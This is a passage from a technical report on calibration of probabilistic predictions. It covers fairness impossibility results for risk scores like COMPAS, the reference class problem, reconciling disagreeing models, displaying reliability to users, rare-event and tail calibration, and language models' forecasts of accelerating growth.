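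For example, a score might take only two values, 80% and 20%, and be perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100 people. The groups differ in their base rate, the share who reoffend.

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 35%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People scored 80% | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 25, of whom 20 reoffend |
| People scored 20% | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
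| Share of non-reoffenders scored 80% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Share of reoffenders scored 20% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is two and a half times as likely to get the high score as such a person in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation for a score divided into high and low:

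$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1 - \text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the share of high-risk people who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%, the formula would give an FPR of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

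Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version for scores with any number of values. They require calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

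The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *a* be the average score of those who reoffend and *b* the average score of those who don't. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b = p, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad b = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-a)$$

If *a* and *b* are the same in two groups with different base rates, the second equation holds for both groups only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that approximate versions of the conditions also conflict, so better engineering can't remove the conflict while base rates differ and outcomes stay uncertain.

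Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the rainy city could complain that its sunny days got worse forecasts than the other city's, but nobody could have predicted which days would be sunny. The researchers accept that this argument assumes fair data. A base rate may itself reflect past discrimination, and COMPAS-style scores are tested against new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on behavior.

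The same arithmetic applies to warnings on a chatbot's answers. If the chatbot is right less often in Swahili than in English, a calibrated warning system will usually flag a larger share of its correct answers in Swahili. If the false alarm rates were made equal, the same warning would indicate a different chance of error in each language.

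## What a calibrated probability says about a single case

In the multicalibration example above, a model stated 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and 80% of them were right. Suppose a user has one of those answers, to a medical question in the first language. The model was right on 90% of the questions in that language, 65% of the medical questions, and 80% of the medical questions in that language. The user's answer belongs to all four sets, but the user wants one number for it. Choosing the narrowest set doesn't determine that number, because someone could split that set again, for example into questions about doses and questions about symptoms, each with its own frequency.

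This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces it to the logician John Venn in the nineteenth century and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it. Alan Hájek argued in an influential 2007 paper, which Hu discusses, that the problem arises under every major interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. For instance, someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the case to base that belief on.

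### From group to individual

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty gene. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure described a group, and Dawid asks whether Jolie was right to read it as her own risk.

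His main example is a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. A forecaster has the results of many students on many exams, and knows nothing else that would distinguish one student or exam from another. The forecaster could use Karl's failure rate on his other exams, say 10%, or the failure rate of other students on the statistics exam, say 40%. Either would be the right number for someone who knew only that figure, but this forecaster knows both.

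There is no obvious way to combine Karl's 10% failure rate with the exam's 40% failure rate. Suppose the failure rate over all students and exams is 20%. One method uses odds, the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing. Karl's odds of failing are 0.11, which is 0.44 times the average odds of 0.25. Multiplying the exam's odds of 0.67 by 0.44 gives 0.30, or a risk of 23%. Another method uses percentage points. Karl's failure rate is 10 points below average, so his risk on this exam is 10 points below 40%, or 30%. The forecaster could check which method works better for students like Karl on exams of similar difficulty, but those students and exams form another reference class, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Dawid notes that a solution exists in principle, but it takes advanced mathematics and is very hard to apply.

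Suppose Karl could retake the same exam as often as he liked. Further facts about other students or exams would not change his long-run failure rate, but Dawid objects to treating that rate as his true risk because the attempts may affect each other. Suppose each pass makes Karl more confident and each failure less so. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same color. Karl's chance of passing is 1/2 at the first attempt, then 2/3 if he passed and 1/3 if he failed. Over many attempts his pass rate settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending largely on early luck. Even if Karl ends up passing 90% of the time, his chance of passing the first attempt was 50%.

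Forecasters usually estimate a person's risk from the records of people who share a few of their characteristics. To estimate the chance that Sam will die in the next year, they look at how often men of his age with similar smoking and drinking habits die within a year. Dawid calls the result an individualized risk and has no doubt that it is useful. It would also be Sam's individual risk if the frequency settled at some value as forecasters matched on more and more characteristics. There is little evidence that it does, and evidence would be hard to collect because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. The frequency in that group is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until the year is over.

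### From individual to group

Dawid then tries the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster's probabilities for individual cases, however the forecaster arrived at them, and asking what frequencies they have to match. This leads to four increasingly strict tests, all of which compare the average forecast over some set of cases with the share of those cases in which the event happened.

- Overall calibration takes all the cases together.
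- Probability calibration takes the cases with the same stated probability. This is the usual definition.
- Subset calibration takes any set that the tester picks without using the outcomes or the forecaster's information, such as every second day.
- Information-based calibration takes any set that the tester can pick using the information the forecaster had at the time, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

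Dawid illustrates the difference with weather that alternates between wet and dry days. A forecaster who says 50% every day passes the first two tests but fails the third, because it rains on every odd-numbered day. Suppose instead that each day has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. The same forecaster now passes the third test, because wet and dry days are equally common in the long run, even among every second day. But the forecaster fails the fourth test, because it rains on 90% of the days that follow rain.

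| Test | Constant 50%, alternating weather | Constant 50%, persistent weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | Pass | Pass |
| By stated probability | Pass | Pass |
| By subset fixed in advance | Fail | Pass |
| By available information | Fail | Fail |

These tests are fair by the forecaster's own standards, because Dawid proved in 1982 that anyone whose forecasts follow from a consistent set of probabilities must be certain of passing all four in the long run. If a forecaster fails, something has happened that had zero probability under those forecasts.

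The fourth test is strict enough to determine the forecasts almost completely. Suppose two forecasters have the same information and both pass, but the first states a probability at least 5 points higher than the second on infinitely many days. Both sets of forecasts come from the shared information, so a tester can use it to pick out those days. The two average forecasts on those days differ by at least 5 points, so the frequency of rain can't match both. The gap between the forecasts of any two forecasters who pass must therefore shrink to zero over time. Dawid calls this result remarkable because group frequencies determine individual probabilities without anyone having to choose a reference class.

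However, the result holds only in the long run. A forecaster could replace the first 1,000 forecasts with random numbers and still count as calibrated, because a finite number of errors does not change an infinite average. The theorem does not determine what any single forecast should be, including one that someone has to act on today.

A calibrated probability is also relative to a body of information. In the persistent weather, a forecaster with no information about past days should say 50%, and one who knows today's weather should say 90% or 10%. Both pass the test for their own information. Their forecasts are consistent because the second forecaster's numbers average 50% over the days when the first says 50%. A forecaster who knew enough physics might say only 0 or 100%. Each number is right for what the forecaster knows, and none is *the* chance of rain. A 50% forecast can therefore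 be correct even if every event has a fixed cause.

The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the right forecasts, and no method can guarantee them in advance. It applies only to cases in a single sequence, which doesn't fit Karl's situation, where many students take and retake many exams.

Dawid says that if he were asked how likely a particular prisoner was to commit a violent act if released, he would state the odds at which he was willing to bet and invite others to check his record on earlier cases. A good record would justify limited confidence in the new number. He would not agree to have that number compared with "objective" individual risks, because "there are no such things". He also suggests that forecasters may do well to ignore some of what they know. Forecasts based on a few characteristics distinguish less sharply between people, but there are enough similar cases to test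 them properly, and a legislature could specify which characteristics to use.

### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

Defenders of calibration within groups often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom Hu quotes, argues that if a risk score were miscalibrated for some group, the same score would be evidence of different probabilities for people in different groups. That would seem to treat people differently because of their group. Legal scholars and computer scientists have written similar things. Hu calls this the Same Meaning picture, and argues that calibration within groups can't give scores that shared meaning because every person belongs to many groups.

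Her example concerns people who all have a risk score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. They fall into eight groups of equal size, with these frequencies:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together. But the outcome occurs for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if she is grouped with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% if she is grouped with women, and 70% if she is grouped with white women of 20. Emily's 8 probably doesn't mean the same as a Black man's 8, because the outcome is more common among the men, but a judge who hears only that the score is calibrated by race and age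 might conclude that it does.

Requiring calibration in every group would remove the ambiguity, but Hu points out that only a perfect predictor could meet that requirement. Any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it got wrong. This argument is weaker against multicalibration, which, as explained above, leaves out groups that nobody can identify in advance. But the example of Emily doesn't depend on this argument. Her race, age and sex are all known, and a developer who had checked only race and age would have missed the problem. Hu accepts that multicalibration can improve individual predictions, but she argues that it makes scores mean the same thing only if the list of groups happens to include the right reference class for every person.

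She adds that the argument would still fail even with a method for finding the right class. A judge with such a method could look up the frequency in Emily's class and would not need an assurance about what her score means.

Hu considers two replies. The first is that the claim was only about averages. If the score is calibrated by race, a randomly chosen white person with an 8 and a randomly chosen Black person with an 8 have the same expected chance. Hu agrees, but thinks this is little comfort to Emily, who is not an average white person. The second is Hedden's idea of unfairness "in virtue of" group membership, which is meant to be weaker than fairness to an individual in every respect but stronger than fairness to a group as a whole. Hu answers that this already assumes the group in question is the one that gives the score its meaning. A judge who acts on Emily's score alone isn't treating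 her as a white person rather than as a woman or a 20-year-old, and no statistic can show otherwise.

Hu is right that passing a calibration test in a few groups doesn't settle what a score means for one person, but failing one is more informative. If the judge replaced 80% with 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women, the Brier score for these people would fall from 0.16 to 0.144. Using the frequencies of all eight groups would lower it to 0.1375. So miscalibration in a group the judge can see is a good reason to change the number, whether or not that group is the "right" one. The improvement also supports the old rule of thumb of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrower classes soon contain too few people for their statistics to be reliable. If Emily's group had 30 people, the standard error of its 70% would be about 8 points, and the judge could hardly tell it from 80%.

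### When two models disagree about a person

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different risks. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that such disagreements need not be common, provided that the people using the models accept the same data and are willing to correct their models. The procedure has four steps:

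1. Find the cases on which the two predictions differ by more than a chosen amount ε. Stop if these are less than a chosen share α of all cases.
2. Split them into those where the first model's prediction is higher and those where the second's is.
3. In each part, compare each model's average prediction with the observed frequency.
4. Take the largest error, allowing for the size of the part, shift that model's predictions there by the difference, and start again.

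Suppose two models agree on 800 of 1,000 defendants, but for the other 200 the first predicts a 70% chance of reoffending and the second 40%. If 90 of those 200 (45%) reoffend, the first model is off by 25 points and the second by 5. Lowering the first model's predictions for the 200 to 45% leaves the two models 5 points apart and improves the first model's Brier score by 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125. The multicalibration loop makes the same kind of correction.

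The general argument is equally short. One of the two parts must contain at least α/2 of all cases. The models' average predictions there differ by at least ε, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more away from the observed frequency. Correcting it lowers its Brier score by at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

As with multicalibration, the corrections must therefore end, and they end only when the models nearly agree on nearly every case. This argument is similar to the one behind Dawid's theorem, but it works with a finite amount of data.

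The procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. Roth and colleagues imagine one world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, each day's chance of rain is either 0 or 100%, but no one could tell the two worlds apart from a record of the weather. If two models both assign a 50% chance, the procedure stops, even if a better-informed forecaster could outperform them. Agreement is also weak evidence that the models are right when they make the same mistakes, as language models trained on similar text may do.

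A third model could start the process again. To allow for this, Roth and colleagues propose attaching a set of test data to a model, so that anyone can challenge it by naming a group for which its predictions are wrong. If the group and the error are both large enough, the model's predictions for that group change. Adding random noise to the checks to prevent overfitting allows one dataset to test a very large number of challenges.

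Roth and colleagues also discuss an objection on behalf of a man called Kasey. Suppose two models agree to within 1 percentage point for 99% of people, but Kasey is in the remaining 1%. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability, but answer that few people are in his position, so it is practical for society to give such cases to a panel of experts or to use whichever prediction is better for him.

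Getting to 99% agreement might be expensive, though. The number of cases needed grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^3\varepsilon^2}$$

compared with 1/(αε²) for estimating the frequency in a single reference class. Leaving out constants, that is about 100,000 cases if the models may differ by more than 10 points for a tenth of people. For the standard in Kasey's example it is about 10 billion. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small, because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. It is an upper limit, and practical needs may be much lower, but the guarantee is realistic only for fairly loose agreement.

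### Choosing the sets that matter

Höltgen (2026) goes further in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, arguing that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. Even casino odds depend on which features the method uses. For example, in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the wheel's symmetry would suggest, and used it successfully in casinos. If no event has a true probability of its own, there is no correct reference class to find. Instead, we choose between methods, and the best one is calibrated on the sets that matter for the decision.

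Höltgen calls a method calibrated on a set if its probabilities add up to the number of events that happen in that set. The sets that matter are those where every event has the same value to the person deciding. Suppose a company uses a chatbot for 1,000 answers. Checking an answer costs 1 and always catches a mistake, while sending out a wrong answer costs 5, so the company should check every answer with a confidence below 80%. If that leaves 600 unchecked answers with a mean confidence of 95%, the company can expect 30 mistakes, costing 150, plus 400 for the checks. This forecast will be exactly right if the unchecked answers are calibrated as a set, even if the chatbot is overconfident in one language and underconfident in another.

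Other decisions require more. If a mistake in a medical answer costs 50, the company also needs calibration on the unchecked medical answers. To compare all possible confidence thresholds, it needs calibration at every stated probability. To compare every possible way of choosing which answers to check, it would need to know which answers are wrong, and Höltgen shows that this requires perfect prediction. A score that served every conceivable decision would therefore have to meet the standard that Hu shows is unattainable, but nobody needs such a score.

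This works well for a company, a hospital or an insurer, which makes many similar decisions and cares about the total. It helps less with a decision that someone makes once. Höltgen thinks Jolie was right to take 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that the number depended on her doctors' method. But we can't expect calibration over a handful of grave decisions, and Höltgen suggests that more caution may be sensible in those than in routine, low-stakes choices. So a doctor who sees hundreds of patients may reasonably treat the same number differently from a patient who chooses once.

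Which sets matter also depends on whose interests count. A court that cares about its total number of errors might be satisfied with a score calibrated by race and age. Emily would want the court to consider the lower frequency among women. They would disagree about what the score is for, and more data on frequencies wouldn't settle that.

### Showing users how similar cases turned out

Someone given a single prediction still needs some indication of how far to trust it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested several such indications in an experiment with 272 people. Participants saw details of 40 Californians, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether each earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone. The other four groups had advice from a model that was right in 80% of the cases, and the information they received about its reliability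 differed between groups.

| What participants saw | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and the model's confidence in each prediction | 82.5% |
| Advice, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Behzad and colleagues found "similar people" by training a second model to predict where the first one made mistakes and using it to sort people into groups. Participants saw the share of correct predictions in the relevant group, so the second model's grouping determined the reference class for them.

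Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, with about 33 right answers out of 40 instead of 31. Overall accuracy probably helped so little because it is the same for every case, so people can't use it to tell which advice to reject.

The results don't show that accuracy on similar people is the best figure to display. Plain confidence scores did slightly better, though the 1-point gap is well within chance. The design left little room for a difference because the researchers picked only cases where both figures were above 80% or both were below it. Even the 1.9-point lead over the group that saw only overall accuracy is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 1.7 points. The experiment supports giving users some information specific to the case, but it provides little evidence about which reference class that information should come from.

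Participants also followed these figures when they were misleading. The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the figures were suitably low in four and too high in the other four. When the figures were low, participants who saw the model's accuracy on similar people had 45% lower odds of following the wrong advice than those who saw only the advice. When the figures were too high, their odds were 88% higher. For participants who saw confidence scores, the odds were 39% lower when the scores were low and nearly three times as high when the scores were too high. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article on the same experiment that draws lessons for doctors, describes the accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, however, people who saw that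 accuracy were more likely to accept such advice than people who saw no reliability figure.

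## Why calibration on routine questions says little about rare events

A model can be well calibrated on everyday questions and still be badly wrong about things that happen once in a hundred or a thousand cases. Suppose a company asks a model how likely each of 10,000 shipments is to go missing. On 9,800 of them the model is perfectly calibrated. On the other 200 it says 1%, but 40 of those shipments (20%) go missing. The 200 make up 2% of the questions, so they add

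$$0.02 \times |0.20 - 0.01| = 0.0038$$

to the expected calibration error (ECE). The best models on Confidence Bench had an ECE of nearly 0.07, so hardly anyone would notice an extra 0.0038. But the company would have planned for two losses among those 200 shipments and suffered 40.

### How many cases a rare event needs

Looking at the low forecasts separately would expose this error, because 40 losses are plenty to count. Rarer events leave much less to count. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing none at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance must be 5% or less:

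$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of 0.1%, that means about 3,000 cases without a single event. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 cases. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million cases without an event.

If an event never occurs in 3,000 test cases, it could still occur at a rate just under 0.1%, or nearly 1,000 times a day in a product that gives a million answers daily. This limit also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 originals, and the model treats all the rewordings of an original alike, the test amounts to 100 cases and supports only the claim that the rate is below 3%.

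Confirming a stated probability is harder than ruling out a high one. If a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to each of 3,000 cases and that probability is correct, about three events should happen, but anything from none to six would be unsurprising. If the true rate were twice as high, the count would still be six or lower about 60% of the time. The usual format also prevents a language model from giving a probability of 0.1%, because it allows only whole-number percentages from 0 to 100.

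### Scores that barely register rare events

On rare events, the Brier score penalizes a bad forecast very little. Stating a probability *p* of 0.1% when the true chance *q* is 1% adds only (*p* − *q*)² = 0.009² = 0.000081 to the expected score. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, adds

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 0.01\ln 10 + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014$$

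nats, the unit for natural logarithms. That is the same penalty as for stating 50% when the true chance is 58.4%. The Brier score adds about 0.007 for that second mistake, almost 90 times as much as for the first.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score, but it can't make up for a lack of events. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 1% every time and another says 0.1%. Separating their average scores by two standard errors takes about 1,100 cases with the logarithmic score and about 2,000 with the Brier score. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens, so one such forecast makes the average penalty infinite regardless of the rest of the record.

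Other scores for rare events depend heavily on how many events a system predicts. *A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) examined the Critical Success Index, which weather researchers use to grade storm forecasts. The index is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. A system that places storms well but makes them all slightly too weak will rarely predict one above the threshold for a severe storm, so it will miss many severe storms. The study corrected each system by adjusting the strength of its forecasts to match past observations, without changing how it ranked places.

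At a threshold that only one radar pixel in 1,238 exceeds, two independently trained copies of the same network differed by 29.5% on the index before the correction, and by 5.3% in the opposite direction after it. In a separate task, which retrained a network for events of different rarity, the correction changed the score by −2% when the event covered 20% of the data and by +251% when it covered 0.26%. The second percentage is large partly because the scores were tiny, and the absolute change never exceeded 0.024. "Calibration" in this work means only that a system predicts about as many events as occur, which is weaker than the definition used elsewhere in this report. Still, a ranking of systems on rare events may mostly reflect which systems predict more of them.

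### When the base rate changes

Developers who have too few rare cases often add extra ones to the test set, which changes what a score means. Suppose a fraud detector is calibrated on 10,000 messages, of which 10% are fraudulent. It gives a score of 50% to 90 of the 1,000 fraudulent messages and 90 of the 9,000 honest ones. In use, only 1% of messages are fraudulent, so 10,000 messages include 100 fraudulent and 9,900 honest ones. If the detector gives a score of 50% to the same share of each kind, 9 fraudulent and 99 honest messages get that score. A message scored at 50% then has a 9 in 108 chance of being fraudulent, or about 8%.

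Bayes' rule gives the general result. In odds form, it multiplies the odds of fraud before seeing the score by a factor that measures how much more common the score is among fraudulent messages than among honest ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{fraud} \mid s)}{P(\text{honest} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{fraud})}{P(s \mid \text{honest})}$$

At a base rate of 10%, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 9. A calibrated score of 50% means the odds afterwards are 1 to 1, so the score multiplies the odds by 9. At a base rate of 1%, the same factor gives odds of 1/99 × 9 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. If one message in 10,000 is fraudulent, a message with that score has about a 0.09% chance of being fraudulent.

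This calculation assumes that scores are distributed the same way among fraudulent messages in both settings, and likewise among honest ones. That would be false if the developer had filled the test set with frauds that were easy to spot. It would also be false if the base rate fell because suspicious kinds of message became rarer, while a message of any given kind stayed just as likely to be fraudulent. The detector would then give fewer high scores, but half of the messages scored at 50% could still be fraudulent. A fall in the base rate doesn't show whether the assumption holds, so the developer needs some labeled messages from the new setting to find out which correction to make, if any.

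### Tail calibration

Many rare events are extreme values of a quantity, such as rainfall, wind speed or the number of people infected. A forecast of such a quantity is a distribution, usually written as *F*(*y*), the probability that the outcome will be *y* or less. The ordinary calibration test uses the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. Over many forecasts, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a tenth of outcomes in each tenth of the distribution.

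Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a separate standard for outcomes above a high threshold *t*. It has two parts. The first is occurrence, meaning that outcomes cross the threshold as often as the forecasts imply:

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_i \left(1 - F_i(t)\right)} \approx 1$$

The second is severity. For each outcome *y* that crossed the threshold, the tester computes its percentile within the part of the forecast above *t*:

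$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i) - F_i(t)}{1 - F_i(t)}$$

These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose forecasts give each of 1,000 days a 2% chance of more than 15 mm of rain and a 0.5% chance of more than 25 mm. About 20 days should then have more than 15 mm. A day with exactly 25 mm has *z* = (0.995 − 0.98)/0.02 = 0.75, so a quarter of those 20 days should have more than 25 mm. If half of them do, the forecasts predict the right number of heavy-rain days but underestimate how much rain falls on them.

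Allen and colleagues require both conditions to hold in the limit as the threshold rises toward the highest possible outcome. Testers can't verify this with any dataset, so they check a few high thresholds and look for a trend.

Forecasts can pass the ordinary test but fail this one, because errors in one group can cancel errors in another. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) constructed an example with two equally common kinds of forecast. One always gives a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, the other always gives a 10% chance, and both probabilities are correct. The table shows where the outcomes fall for 1,000 forecasts of each kind.

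| Percentile of the forecast | 20% kind | 10% kind | Both kinds | Calibrated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 80 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 80 to 90 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 90 to 95 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 95 to 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The totals are exactly right, so recalibration based on the pooled percentiles would change nothing. But the tail starts at the 80th percentile for the 20% kind and at the 90th for the 10% kind. Of the 300 outcomes above the threshold, 110 fall in the lower half of their predicted tail (100 of the first kind and 10 of the second), where there should be 150.

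Better scores don't solve the problem either. The usual score for a forecast distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold *z*:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\right)^2 dz$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the outcome *y* is at or below *z*, and 0 otherwise. Allen and colleagues build on a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb about proper scoring rules, which include CRPS. For any such rule, some forecast has the wrong kind of tail but an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Roughly, a forecaster can copy the true distribution up to a very high level and make up the rest. The higher that level, the less the made-up tail worsens the expected score. Using several scoring rules at once doesn't fix this.

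Allen and colleagues compared two statistical corrections using 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, based on 51 runs of a weather model. One correction assumes a logistic distribution, and the other assumes a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was far too light. Above 10 mm and 15 mm, roughly the wettest 1% and 0.5% of cases, it failed the tests for both occurrence and severity, with p-values of practically zero.

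The extreme value version did much better, though not perfectly. Above 10 mm it failed the severity test (p = 0.01). Above 15 mm it passed that test (p = 0.83) but narrowly failed the occurrence test (p = 0.04). Only about 400 cases exceed 15 mm, so faults are harder to detect there. The p-values are also too small, because the tests treat all cases as independent even though neighboring stations share storms.

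### Training and recalibrating for the tail

A developer can make tail calibration part of the training objective. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, for three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 weather stations. They used a threshold of 12.5 meters per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceed. They first trained the same neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had very similar CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor, so choosing among them by CRPS would have left tail calibration to chance.

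They then tried two changes to the objective. One adds a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, which combines occurrence and severity in a single number. The other adds a second CRPS that counts only thresholds above 12.5 meters per second, which gives accuracy there more weight. The table gives the change in each error compared with ordinary training, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Addition to the objective | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
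| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple linear model | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| | Extra CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| | Extra CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative neural network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| | Extra CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The linear model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but from a very low level, and its tail miscalibration fell by more in absolute terms. The extra CRPS still seems the better choice, since it nearly halved tail miscalibration in all three models while adding little overall miscalibration. The trade-off arises because the models are imperfect. The first two assume that wind speeds follow a bell curve cut off at zero, and settings that fit the middle of the distribution may not fit its tail. If a model could represent the true distribution exactly, the same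 settings would be best for both.

Shahroudi and Kull propose a method for models that a developer can't retrain. It fits two corrections on past forecasts with known outcomes. One adjusts the stated chance of exceeding a threshold to match observed frequencies. The other reshapes the forecast above the threshold so that past outcomes there would have been evenly spread. The relative probabilities of outcomes below the threshold stay the same. On eight standard datasets, with the threshold set so that about 10% of outcomes exceeded it, the method reduced average tail miscalibration from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. Recalibrating the whole distribution reduced it only to 16.5.

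The correction for severity depends entirely on past cases above the threshold, which may be few. One of the eight datasets had between three and eight. Shahroudi and Kull therefore varied the number of tail cases in simulations. When the forecasts were already calibrated, fitting the full correction on about five tail cases raised tail miscalibration by 26 points. It raised miscalibration by 2 points when the forecasts were moderately wrong, and reduced it only when they were badly wrong.

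A cautious version gives the correction a weight of *m*/(*m* + 50), where *m* is the number of tail cases, and otherwise leaves the forecast alone. Rafe and Das used the same formula for small groups. With five cases the weight is 9%, so the forecast barely changes. This version raised miscalibration by less than a point for calibrated forecasts and reduced the error by about 6 points for moderately wrong ones. A developer with five tail cases can't tell whether its forecasts are calibrated or moderately wrong, so making almost no correction is a sensible default. With about 200 cases, the full correction worked best. Shahroudi and Kull fixed the 50 in advance and don't claim that it suits other problems.

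### When more capable models forecast growth

Users can also ask a general-purpose language model for a forecast distribution. More capable models usually forecast better, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an exception for quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by an index that combines many benchmarks. Each model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast, which the researchers scored by CRPS. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, where a negative number means that more capable models did worse.

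| Forecast | Series | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | about 330 questions | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | about 330 questions | −0.42 |
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | 1,339 seasons | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 16 weeks ahead | 1,339 seasons | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | 50 epidemics | −0.62 |
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | −0.54 |
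| House prices from the end of 2005 | 19 US cities | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| Recent influenza seasons | 50 regional seasons | +0.14 |

The simulated epidemics help explain the pattern. Models received 60 days of rising, unlabeled case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A simulated public health measure later slowed every epidemic. The more capable models recognized the exponential growth and extended it further. When straight-line growth replaced the exponential curve but the crash remained, the correlation was +0.61, so a crash alone doesn't cause the problem. The problem probably didn't appear with influenza because its seasonal peaks are less extreme.

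Size and later training both seem to contribute. Merrill and colleagues had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, at 70 and 405 billion parameters, continue series of numbers. On simulated epidemics, tuning raised the CRPS, a measure of forecast error, at least tenfold in 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. On series with straight-line growth and no crash, tuning never raised it that much at either size.

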